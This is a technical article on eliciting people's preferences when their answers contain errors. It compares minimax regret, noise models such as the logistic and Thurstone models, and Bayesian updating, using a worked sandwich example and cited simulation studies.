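| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 18% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

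Repeated choices between gambles suggest error rates of 8% to 18%. At a 10% error rate, the true weights are more likely than not to have been ruled out by the seventh answer.

With hard constraints, each further answer narrows the feasible set but adds another chance of wrongly excluding the true weights. A longer questionnaire therefore gives a more definite recommendation, but the feasible set behind it is less likely to contain the true weights.

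A wrong answer that excludes the true weights can still leave the best alternative available, as the mistake on "fish or ham?" shows. It depends on whether the question included the person's favourite. Duck beats ham at every weight where duck is the best sandwich, so the answer "ham over duck" rules out all of those weights, and no later answer can make duck the best choice again. With any number of alternatives and criteria, a single wrong answer to a question that includes the favourite rules it out permanently, apart from exact ties. Adaptive methods concentrate their questions on the leading candidates, so those questions are especially likely to include the favourite.

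### Minimax regret

As long as the feasible set contains weights that favour different alternatives, the software needs a rule for choosing an alternative. The robust approach usually uses minimax regret, which Boutilier and colleagues define in three steps.

The pairwise maximum regret of recommending *x* when *y* is available is the most the person could lose by getting *x* instead of *y*:

PMR(*x*, *y*) = the maximum of *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*) over all weights in *W*.

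The maximum regret of *x* is the largest of these losses over all the alternatives the person could have had:

MR(*x*) = the maximum of PMR(*x*, *y*) over all *y*.

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any alternative achieves:

MMR = the minimum of MR(*x*) over all *x*.

The rule recommends the alternative for which this value is smallest. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as a game against an adversary, who sees the recommendation and then picks the feasible weights that make it look worst. They also explain that "regret" here measures how much harm could result from the software lacking the true weights, not how the person feels.

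The next table gives the pairwise maximum regrets that Adam and Destercke calculate for the four sandwiches before the first question.

| Recommended | Cheese instead | Duck instead | Fish instead | Ham instead | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Duck | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each entry can be checked by looking only at the two ends of the feasible interval, because the difference in utility between two sandwiches is linear in the flavour weight and so is largest at one end. For example, someone who cares only about cheapness loses 9 by getting duck, which is worth 0 to them, instead of cheese, which is worth 9. Ham has the smallest maximum regret, so the software would recommend it if it had to choose without asking anything.

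A more familiar cautious rule, called maximin, picks the option whose worst possible utility is highest. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, compares it with minimax regret in a small example with three possible utility functions. The first option is worth 8, 2 or 1 under them, the second 7, 7 or 1, and the third 2 in every case. Maximin picks the third option because its utility can't fall below 2. Minimax regret picks the second, which is never more than 1 below the best available option, whereas the third could be 6 below. Minimax regret is less conservative than maximin because it limits how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one.

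The software also uses these quantities to choose its questions. In the current-solution strategy, it asks the person to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that causes its maximum regret. Ham's regret of 3 comes from duck, so the first question is "ham or duck?".

Boutilier and colleagues show that neither reply to such a question can contradict the person's earlier answers, because each reply leaves at least one feasible weight. Some feasible weight must favour duck over ham, or else recommending ham instead of duck could not cause any regret. Some feasible weight must also make ham at least as good as duck. Otherwise duck would be better at every feasible weight, so its maximum regret would be lower than ham's and the software would have recommended duck.

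### Why reported regret never rises

Adam and Destercke prove that minimax regret can't increase as answers arrive. The proof takes three short steps:

1. The new feasible set lies inside the old one. A maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole set, so no pairwise maximum regret rises.
2. An alternative's maximum regret is the largest of its pairwise values. None of those has risen, so the maximum regret hasn't risen either.
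3. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret. If every alternative's value has stayed the same or fallen, so has the smallest one.

Adam and Destercke count this steady decline as a notable advantage of the robust approach, and it is one when the answers are truthful. The true weights then stay in the feasible set, so the actual loss (how much less utility the recommendation has than the best option under the true weights) can't exceed the reported maximum regret. When that maximum reaches zero, the recommendation is certainly the best option.

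But the proof relies only on the feasible set shrinking, which happens whether the answers are true or false. In the sandwich example, even someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would bring the reported regret to zero after at most three questions. Once an error has removed the true weights, the reported regret is calculated over a set that excludes them, so it places no limit on the actual loss.

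Boutilier and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the midpoint strategy, which brings minimax regret below any chosen level after a known number of questions. Their proof relies on each answer halving an interval, which happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

### A wrong recommendation with zero regret

Before the first question, the software recommends ham to the person with a flavour weight of 0.9, with a maximum regret of 3. The actual loss is 2, because duck is worth 9 to this person and ham is worth only 7.

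The software asks "ham or duck?" The correct answer, duck, would end the procedure at once with the right sandwich. Suppose the person says ham by mistake. The feasible set now contains weights from 0 to 0.7. Ham's maximum regret is 2, because cheese is worth 2 more than ham to someone who cares only about cheapness. The software therefore switches to cheese, which has a maximum regret of 0.8. This maximum occurs at a weight of 0.7, where cheese is worth 6.2 and ham and duck are each worth 7.

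Cheese is the worst of the four sandwiches for this person. The actual loss has risen from 2 to 3.6, while the reported regret has fallen from 3 to 0.8. Boutilier and colleagues let the software stop once minimax regret falls below an acceptable level. If that level were 1, the software would stop here.

If the software continues, ham and duck tie as the strongest rivals to cheese. Suppose it asks "cheese or ham?" and the person correctly says ham. The feasible set then runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Ham is the best sandwich throughout that range, so its maximum regret is zero. The software stops and recommends ham as provably optimal, although duck is better by 2. Asking "cheese or duck?" instead would have led to the same result.

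| Stage | Feasible flavour weights | Recommendation | Reported maximum regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0 to 1 | Ham | 3 | 2 |
| After the wrong answer "ham over duck" | 0 to 0.7 | Cheese | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| After the correct answer "ham over cheese" | 0.5 to 0.7 | Ham | 0 | 2 |

The person is no better off than if the software had asked nothing. The only change is that a possible loss of 3 now appears as zero. This is worse than having no guarantee, because a user or business might reasonably stop looking for alternatives once the software reports that none can be better.

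### A test with simulated users

Escamocher and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure occurs in larger problems. They generated 1,000 random alternatives, each best for some weights, and scored them on three to six criteria. For each number of criteria, they simulated 100 people with random weights who answered each question wrongly with probability 0.1. They recorded how often each method recommended the person's true favourite.

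The first method used minimax regret with the current-solution strategy. The second was Bayesian and treated each answer as uncertain evidence. The third, their own, counted mistakes and kept the weights that conflicted with the fewest answers. They tested it with two ways of choosing questions, and the table gives the results for the faster one.

| Criteria | Minimax regret: favourite found | Questions | Bayesian: favourite found | Questions | Mistake-counting: favourite found | Questions |
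|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 4.6 | 97% | 12.1 | 100% | 10.7 |
| 4 | 34% | 7.8 | 99% | 17.9 | 100% | 22.2 |
| 5 | 34% | 11.9 | 97% | 26.5 | 97% | 30.4 |
| 6 | 28% | 16.7 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% | 35.9 |

The regret method asked less than half as many questions as the other two, but it stopped too early because it treated every answer as correct, which made its feasible set shrink quickly. It took 3.4 to 4.1 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 for the Bayesian method, so its shorter runs also took less computing time in total. The faster mistake-counting variant took only about 0.04 seconds per question. The slower one took 0.3 to 4.8 seconds and found the favourite in 99% to 100% of runs.

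The survival formula predicts results of roughly this size. It gives the following chances that the true weights were still in the feasible set after the average numbers of questions that the regret method asked.

| Criteria | Chance that the true weights survive | Favourite found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 44% | 34% |
| 5 | 28% | 34% |
| 6 | 17% | 28% |

We shouldn't expect an exact match. The number of questions varied between runs, and short runs raise the average chance of survival above the value for a run of average length. The method can also find the favourite after it has lost the true weights, if the mistakes were about other alternatives. This may explain why it did better than the formula predicted with five and six criteria. It did worse with four, but each percentage comes from only 100 runs and has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 10 could be partly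 chance.

Hard constraints would fail less often if each question were asked until two answers agreed. This gives the same 2.8% error rate as a majority of three answers and takes 2.18 answers per question on average. With four criteria, the regret method's 7.8 questions would become about 17 answers, and the constraints would avoid ruling out the true weights about 80% of the time. The Bayesian method used about 18 answers in the same problem and found the favourite in 99% of runs. The figures for repetition are only estimates, because Escamocher and colleagues didn't test it, and they assume that errors are independent. But they suggest that a method that tolerates errors gains more from new questions than hard constraints gain from repeated ones.

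The regret method's low scores may not predict how well it would work for real people, because Escamocher and colleagues counted only whether a method found the exact favourite. With 1,000 alternatives, the second or tenth best may be almost as good, but recommending either counts as a failure, just as a terrible recommendation does. The researchers warn that the recommendation after an error "may be abysmal", but these results can't show how often that happens.

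The simulated people also made mistakes the way the mistake-counting method assumes, independently and with the same probability on every question. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that real people make far more mistakes when two options are close in value. Those mistakes often do less harm, because the person values the two options almost equally. A constant error rate produces too many mistakes on easy questions, where a wrong answer removes much of the feasible set. The test may therefore exaggerate how much utility a regret-based method would lose in practice.

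Still, the gap is very large, and its explanation doesn't depend on the details of the simulation. A regret-based method cannot recover from a wrong answer about the favourite, whatever caused the mistake.

### The case for minimax regret

Boutilier and colleagues proposed minimax regret so that software could make a sensible recommendation before it fully knows a person's utility function. They explicitly leave out people who express inconsistent preferences, but in their conclusion they call robustness to typical user errors critical if such tools are to be widely used.

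Boutilier and colleagues make a good case for minimax regret when the information is incomplete but true. A Bayesian method needs a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions before the first answer, and a reasonable one is hard to construct for a wide range of users. Upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain and to compute with. Minimax regret also limits the loss in each individual case, while a Bayesian recommendation is only good on average. They report that this matters to procurement clients, who don't want to "leave money on the table" even if that is unlikely.

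Wrong answers undermine the last argument in particular. The limit on the loss holds only if every answer was correct, which the software can't verify. The client who wanted a guarantee instead of a probability therefore gets a limit that only probably holds.

The approach worked well in simulations by Boutilier and colleagues, where users answered every question accurately. One simulation used a car-rental problem with almost 62 billion possible configurations and a utility model with 150 unknown numbers. The current-solution strategy reduced average minimax regret from about 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero within 160. If the users had made mistakes just 1% of the time, the true utility function would still have been consistent with all the answers in 45% of cases after 80 questions and in 20% after 160. At a 10% error rate, it would have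 remained consistent after 80 questions in only about one in 4,600 cases.

These figures overstate the practical danger, because a wrong answer in this problem affects the bounds on only one of the 150 numbers. Many such mistakes would exclude the true utility function without changing which car ranks first. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest treating "I don't know" as a constraint that the two options have similar utilities. This could prevent some mistakes on close questions, where people make most of them. But it is still a hard constraint, and it doesn't help when someone is confident and wrong.

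Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) treat the problem as a reason to use a different method. In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, they list four requirements for practical use, which are fast responses, manageable questions, the ability to handle large problems, and robustness to inconsistent and contradictory feedback. They say that existing work on minimax regret doesn't meet the robustness requirement. They were introducing their own alternative, but Boutilier and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap nine years earlier.

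At least one study has also tested minimax regret with real people. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) describes a trial in which 40 participants used UTPREF, software that helps students find rental accommodation. UTPREF builds an incomplete model of each person's utility function and uses minimax regret to recommend homes. The study examined whether it found the best or nearly the best homes, and whether people understood and accepted the minimax regret criterion.

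In a 2009 presentation, Boutilier summarised what was apparently this study, a user study with Braziunas then under review. Participants found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, although they accepted some types of question more readily than others. They reached nearly optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching a small database took, and were very satisfied.

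This is encouraging, because real participants presumably made some mistakes and still got good recommendations. However, the summary includes no figures and comes from the people who developed the method. Satisfaction is also a poor test for this failure, because a student who wrongly rules out the best flat early may never see it again and can still be quite happy with the recommended one.

The trial and the simulation by Escamocher and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. A method can miss the exact favourite in most cases and still recommend something nearly as good, especially if people mostly make mistakes between options they like almost equally. To find out how often that happens, a study would have to record people's wrong answers and measure how much utility they lose from each one.

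## Probability models of response error

A method that treats answers as uncertain evidence needs a noise model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the person's true preferences. Treating answers as hard constraints amounts to using a noise model in which the person always names the better option. More realistic models allow mistakes, but they differ in how likely a mistake is on each question.

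### Four noise models

The simplest model, which Escamocher and colleagues used in their simulations, gives every question the same error rate *ρ*. If *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*), then

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 − *ρ*.

With an error rate of 10%, the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 picks duck over cheese 90% of the time. They also pick duck over fish 90% of the time, although they prefer duck to cheese by 3.6 points of utility and duck to fish by only 1.4.

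Thurstone's model makes the error rate depend on this difference. Each time the person considers an option, they misjudge its utility by a random amount from a normal distribution, and they pick whichever option seems better at that moment. If the two misjudgements are independent and each has standard deviation *σ*, then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / (*σ*√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

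The logistic model has a similar shape but a simpler formula. It bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and often that of Duncan Luce, who developed it further in 1959:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))).

The number *β* describes how reliably the person answers. At *β* = 0 they choose either option with equal probability, and as *β* grows they approach perfect accuracy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the formula from the same assumption that people misjudge utilities, but with errors from the skewed Gumbel distribution instead of the normal. Some researchers write the model with a "temperature" equal to 1/*β*. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in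 utility, so a person who answered a question correctly 90% of the time would now do so 75% of the time.

The fourth model treats the preference itself as random. The person answers every question correctly, but according to weights that vary from one answer to the next. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is then the probability that the weights used for that answer rank *x* above *y*. For the sandwiches, suppose the flavour weight averages 0.9 and falls below any value *t* with probability *t*⁹. The person picks fish over duck only when the weight falls below 2/3, which happens 2.6% of the time.

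The table gives the probability of the correct answer to each of the six questions. The logistic column uses *β* = 1, and the Thurstone column uses *σ*√2 = 1.65, which makes the two models agree on duck and fish.

| Correct answer | Difference in utility | Constant error rate | Thurstone | Logistic | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish over ham | 0.6 | 90% | 64% | 65% | 92% |
| Duck over fish | 1.4 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 97% |
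| Ham over cheese | 1.6 | 90% | 83% | 83% | 99.8% |
| Duck over ham | 2.0 | 90% | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Fish over cheese | 2.2 | 90% | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| Duck over cheese | 3.6 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Thurstone's model and the logistic model are hard to tell apart unless one option is much better than the other. At a difference of 6 points, the logistic model predicts a mistake about once in 400 answers, while Thurstone's predicts one about once in 7,200. A single absurd answer therefore has a larger effect on a method based on Thurstone's model.

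With random weights, the reliability of an answer depends less on the size of the difference than on how far the weight has to move to reverse the preference. Ham over cheese is the most reliable answer in that column, even though the difference is only 1.6 points, because the flavour weight would have to fall below 0.5 to reverse it.

People can also answer with numbers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) adds the error to the response instead of the utility, so a person who values a gamble at $4 might report $4.50. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) apply this idea to ratios, such as "duck is twice as good as fish". They use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method, and assume that the logarithm of each stated ratio equals the logarithm of the true ratio plus a normally distributed error.

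### Which model fits human answers

People contradict themselves far more often when two options are close in value, so a constant error rate fits their answers badly. In both Thurstone's model and the logistic model, errors become more likely as the options get closer in value.

They also imply that any two questions with the same difference in utility are equally hard, which is false. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment never wavered between two guaranteed sums, but often wavered between gambles that were just as close in value. Random preferences explain this, because people prefer more money whatever their attitude to risk. But random preferences alone would never lead someone to choose the smaller sum by mistake, so a realistic model probably needs a small constant error rate as well.

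Inferring the strength of a preference from choice frequencies has the same weakness. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and accurate health information over dangerously wrong advice. The logistic model assigns both improvements the same value because people choose them equally often. The paper also reports that the model poorly predicted the preference strengths that people stated directly.

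Some researchers think that people also answer unreliably when two options are very different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that such options may lack a common ground for comparison. In their model, the person has an ideal option and prefers whichever alternative is closer to it. If *P* and *Q* are the squared distances of the two alternatives from the ideal, the probability of choosing the first is

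Φ((*Q* − *P*) / (*σ*₀√(*P*² + *Q*²))),

where *σ*₀ sets the amount of noise and Φ may be either the normal or the logistic curve. With squared distances of 1 and 3, the fraction is 0.63/*σ*₀. With 101 and 103 it is only 0.014/*σ*₀, so the person practically tosses a coin.

This formula doesn't quite match the argument. If one alternative is exactly the ideal, the fraction is 1/*σ*₀ however distant the other one is, so the person can reliably compare two very different options. Under the formula, answers become unreliable when both options are far from what the person wants. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that dissimilar options are hard to compare and don't test this on people. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues offers little support for the assumption, since the number of features on which two patients differed had no clear effect on consistency.

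### When repeating a question helps

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works if mistakes are independent, but it works least well on close questions. Under the logistic model with *β* = 1, the person gets "fish or ham?" wrong 35% of the time, and taking the majority of three answers reduces this only to 29%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 30 answers.

Repeating a question can also show how strong a preference is. With a constant error rate, the proportion of duck answers shows only that duck is better than fish. Under the logistic model with a known *β* of 1, a proportion of 80% implies a difference of 1.4 points. The difference between duck and fish is 6*w* − 4, so the flavour weight must be 0.9. A person who never made mistakes would always choose duck, which would show only that the weight is above 2/3.

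None of this works if the mistake recurs, for example because the person misread "duck" on the menu. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, studied what software can still learn then. They considered *n* items with a true order and exactly one answer for each pair. Each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + *γ*, for some fixed *γ* > 0, and errors on different pairs are independent.

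The exact order then cannot be recovered reliably when *n* is large. Two neighbours in the true order compare the same way with every other item, so only their direct comparison can tell them apart, and it may be wrong. But Braverman and Mossel prove that the order that conflicts with the fewest answers is probably close to the true one. The average item is a constant number of places from its true position, however long the list, and the worst-placed item is off by at most a constant multiple of log *n*. If the software could get fresh answers to repeated questions, it could recover the entire order by using an ordinary sorting procedure and asking each question about log *n* times.

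New questions therefore offer some protection against errors that repetition can't fix. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's formulas quantify this protection for ratio judgements. If errors are independent, asking a person to compare duck and fish twice instead of once halves the variance of the estimated difference between them. Asking once about each of the six pairs of duck, fish, ham and cheese halves the variance for every pair. In the six-question estimate of the difference between duck and fish, their direct comparison has half the weight, and their comparisons with ham and cheese have the rest. A persistent mistake in the direct comparison thus distorts the estimate half as much as it would if that question were repeated any number of times.

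This protection requires errors to differ from question to question. Braverman and Mossel note that the errors don't have to be fully independent, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin, whatever the other answers were. An influence that acts on all the questions, such as a menu with prices in large type, can violate even this weaker condition.

### Can software tell noise from taste?

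The calculation that turned 80% into a flavour weight of 0.9 relied on knowing *β*. Software usually has to infer *β* from the same answers, and the answers to one question aren't enough. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that, in general, choice frequencies reveal only the difference in utility divided by the amount of noise. A careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can therefore produce the same 80%.

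A second question can help determine *w* and *β*, because the sandwiches' scores fix the scale of utility. If the person picks duck over fish 80% of the time and fish over ham 65% of the time, the logistic formula gives two equations, *β*(6*w* − 4) = 1.4 and *β*(4*w* − 3) = 0.6. Their only solution is *w* = 0.9 and *β* = 1.

However, this works only if the logistic model is right. Suppose the same person has a constant error rate of 10%, so both proportions are 90%. The equations then give a flavour weight of 0.5 and a *β* of about −2.2. According to this solution, the person likes ham better than fish and fish better than duck, but usually names the sandwich they like less. It fits both proportions exactly, and it is absurd only because we assume that people try to name what they prefer.

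Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a person's goals from their actions instead of asking questions. They describe the person by a reward function *R*, which corresponds to the utility function, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and carelessness. Both are unknown, and the software is given only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). They assume it has perfect data on this behaviour in every situation, so collecting more can't help.

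Their first theorem states that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. Someone who always picks duck may be perfectly rational and love duck, may hate it and always choose what they like least, or may have no preferences and say "duck" out of habit. So whatever the software does on the person's behalf, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

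When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A program can turn the correct explanation into its exact opposite with very little extra code, by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back. A short program can also construct each of the three extreme explanations directly from the behaviour. A realistic explanation would have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that it needs a longer program than the extreme explanations do.

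They conclude that software needs assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't justify, which they call normative assumptions. Every noise model in this section contains one. Requiring an error rate below 50% or a positive *β* means assuming that people name the better option more often than the worse one. Ruling out negative weights means assuming that nobody prefers a sandwich for being expensive or bland.

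These assumptions are easy to accept for sandwiches, because people who answer a plain question about lunch have little reason to say the opposite of what they think. The theorem means that no number of answers can confirm the assumptions, though it doesn't make them doubtful. Economists face the same problem when they test theories of choice. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), nobody can test expected utility theory on variable choices without restricting how the choices may vary.

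Other kinds of data can replace some assumptions with weaker ones:

- Numerical answers can expose the amount of noise. Suppose someone calls duck twice as good as fish, fish twice as good as ham, but duck only three times as good as ham. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's formula estimates from the mismatch that this person's ratios are typically off by about 18%. An estimate from three answers is very rough, and a bias that leaves the ratios consistent would escape it.
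- Response times can separate preference from noise in cases where choices alone can't, according to a 2021 study cited in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026).
- Choices among three options reveal things that pairs conceal. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes a particular two-part decision process and recovers the preference from how a third option changes the relative popularity of the other two.

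Three-way questions are especially useful when the preference itself varies. Suppose one person ranks fish, duck and ham sandwiches in that order half the time and in the reverse order the other half, and another person ranks them at random. Given any two of the sandwiches, both people pick each one half the time. Given all three, the first person never picks duck, while the second picks it a third of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a corresponding result for groups of people with different preferences, where identifying the mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three options.

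Asking people whether they made a mistake is not a fully reliable way to identify errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. They also describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The same call is therefore consistent with opposite goals. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they already knew what each step meant.

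### What happens when the noise model is wrong

Using the wrong noise model is sometimes harmless. Suppose the person has a constant error rate of 10%, but the software assumes the logistic model with *β* = 1 and asks all six sandwich questions equally often. With enough answers, the best-fitting flavour weight is about 0.94 instead of 0.9, and the software still recommends duck.

A wrong value of *β* can do more damage. Suppose the person is careless, with a *β* of 0.25, but the software assumes 1 and keeps asking "cheese or ham?". The person says ham 60% of the time. The software infers a difference of 0.4 points when the real difference is 1.6, so it estimates a flavour weight of 0.6 and recommends ham. Repeating the question would only increase its confidence in the wrong weight.

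Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a logistic model with the wrong *β* still ranks everything correctly. Their theorem doesn't apply to weights that must sum to one, because it relies on reward functions that can have any scale, so that a wrong *β* only stretches or shrinks the inferred utilities. The software can avoid the problem by letting the weights' total vary, or equivalently by estimating *β*, as long as it asks at least two different questions.

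Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong *β* is the only misspecification of a logistic model that always preserves the full ranking. Under other misspecifications, the model still identifies the best option if people choose every option at least occasionally and the best one most often, and if the reward function is flexible enough to match all the observed frequencies. A model that assumes people make no errors, the counterpart of hard constraints, is not robust to any misspecification.

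These results concern whether the inferred preferences are exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a slightly wrong model of human behaviour leads to slightly wrong preferences. They first show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is always a possible true model of behaviour that is almost identical to the assumed one but makes the inferred preferences very wrong. They construct this model by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they consider such a mismatch unlikely in practice.

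Their second answer is more hopeful. They prove that the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most

(2/*c*) × (the difference between the true and assumed behaviour),

where *c* is a positive number that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the preferences move away from their best values. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If the bound applies, improving the model of behaviour tightens the limit on the error in the preferences.

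The logistic model meets the condition for the sandwiches, but *c* becomes very small when answers are nearly certain. With *β* = 1, a frequency of 99% implies a difference of 4.6 points, while 99.9% implies 6.9, so a tiny error in the assumed probability causes a large error in utility. A constant error rate doesn't meet the condition, because its probabilities stay flat and then jump at the tipping point.

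Hong and colleagues tested the hopeful result in simple navigation tasks and a spacecraft-landing game. Their simulated people were short-sighted, misunderstood how the world worked or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The error in the inferred goal shrank as the assumed behaviour moved closer to that of the real players. However, the "real" behaviour came from a computer model trained to imitate the ten players together, and the software had to infer only one number in each task.

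In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. That measure registers a change when all of a person's utilities are doubled, though no preference changes, and almost none when very small utilities switch sign, though every preference is reversed. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure based on how the inferred preferences rank possible behaviours. They prove that for the logistic model and a wide class of others, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can go with a very large error in the inferred preferences.

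For example, if the person prefers duck to fish by 0.01 points and *β* is 1, they pick duck 50.25% of the time, so a drop of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. This error matters little if the person is almost indifferent, since either sandwich will do, but it matters a great deal if they have a strong preference and answer almost at random. The frequency alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

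Systematic errors cause the most trouble in practice. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with different kinds of irrationality and compared software that used the correct model of each kind with software that always used a logistic noise model. Using the wrong model harmed the results far more than the irrationality did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a small nearby reward because the larger one was out of sight. The software with the logistic noise model therefore estimated that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

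Large price labels on a menu could mislead software about sandwich preferences in the same way. If the labels make the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 answer as though it were 0.6, the person will usually pick ham over duck. A logistic model will fit these answers well, but the fitted weight will be wrong.

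## Bayesian elicitation with noisy answers

A noise model gives the probability of each answer for a person whose weights are known. Software faces the reverse problem, because it has the answers and needs the weights. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over the weights and then repeat four steps:

1. Find the alternative with the highest expected utility.
2. Recommend it and stop if the expected loss is small enough.
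3. Otherwise, ask the question whose answer should help most.
4. Use the noise model to update the distribution, and return to the first step.

### Updating on contradictory answers

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | answer) = P(answer | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(answer).

Here P(*w*) is the prior, and the noise model gives the likelihood, P(answer | *w*). Dividing by P(answer), the overall probability of the answer, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

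In the sandwich example, suppose every flavour weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first and the person has a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly. They answer "fish over duck" and "duck over ham", and no weighted sum can reproduce both. The first answer is correct for flavour weights up to 2/3, and the second for weights from 0.7 upwards.

| Flavour weight | Prior | Probability of "fish over duck" | Probability of "duck over ham" | Product of the three | Posterior |
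|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 66.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0600 | 68.7% |
| 2/3 to 0.7 | 3.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 to 1 | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0270 | 30.9% |

Hard constraints would have ruled out every weight. Here, the region that holds the true weight of 0.9 keeps 31% of the probability, almost exactly its share before the first question, because the two answers nearly cancel. In each of the two large regions, one answer is correct and the other is a mistake, so neither region gains on the other. An error rate of 1% or 30% would have given almost the same result.

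The software asks "fish or duck?" again, and this time the person says duck. Multiplying the three products by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gives 0.0060, 0.0003 and 0.0243, so the region from 0.7 upwards now has 79% of the probability. The two answers about fish and duck cancel exactly, so the posterior is the same as if the person had only said "duck over ham".

This calculation treats the repeated answer as independent of the first. If the person had said "fish over duck" both times because they had misread the menu, the second answer would add no information, but the formula would still reduce the probability of the correct region from 31% to 5%.

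### Recommending and stopping

The expected utility of an alternative is its average utility over the posterior. When utility is a weighted sum, we can compute this from the average weights alone. After the two conflicting answers, the average flavour weight is 0.494, and cheese (7.02) and ham (7.00) are practically tied, ahead of fish (5.98) and duck (4.94). After the repeated question, the average flavour weight is 0.747, and duck leads with 7.47 to ham's 7.00.

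To decide whether to stop, the software calculates the expected loss of its recommendation *x*:

EL(*x*) = the average over the posterior of [the highest utility of any alternative − *u*(*x*)].

This is how much worse off the person would be, on average, than if the software had their exact weights. The last column below gives the actual loss for comparison.

| Stage | Probability that the flavour weight is at least 0.7 | Recommendation | Expected loss | Actual loss |
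|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 30% | Ham or cheese (tied) | 0.95 | 2.0 or 3.6 |
| After "fish over duck" | 5% | Cheese | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| After "duck over ham" | 31% | Cheese, barely | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| After "duck over fish" | 79% | Duck | 0.87 | 0 |

The first wrong answer also misleads the Bayesian method, which recommends the worst sandwich with an expected loss of only 0.22. But the next answer conflicts with the first, and the expected loss rises to 0.96. Minimax regret can never rise in this way, so it can't show that new evidence has made an earlier conclusion doubtful.

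The threshold for stopping has to be low enough to allow for this. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would have stopped after the first answer and recommended cheese, whereas with 0.1 it would have continued. If the person then said "duck over ham" twice more, the expected loss would fall to 0.12 and then to 0.01, and the software would recommend duck after five answers, one of them wrong.

### Choosing the next question

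A question is worth asking if the answer could lead to a better recommendation, and the expected value of information measures how much better the recommendation is likely to be on average. For each possible answer, the software works out which alternative it would recommend and that alternative's expected utility. It then averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of the current recommendation.

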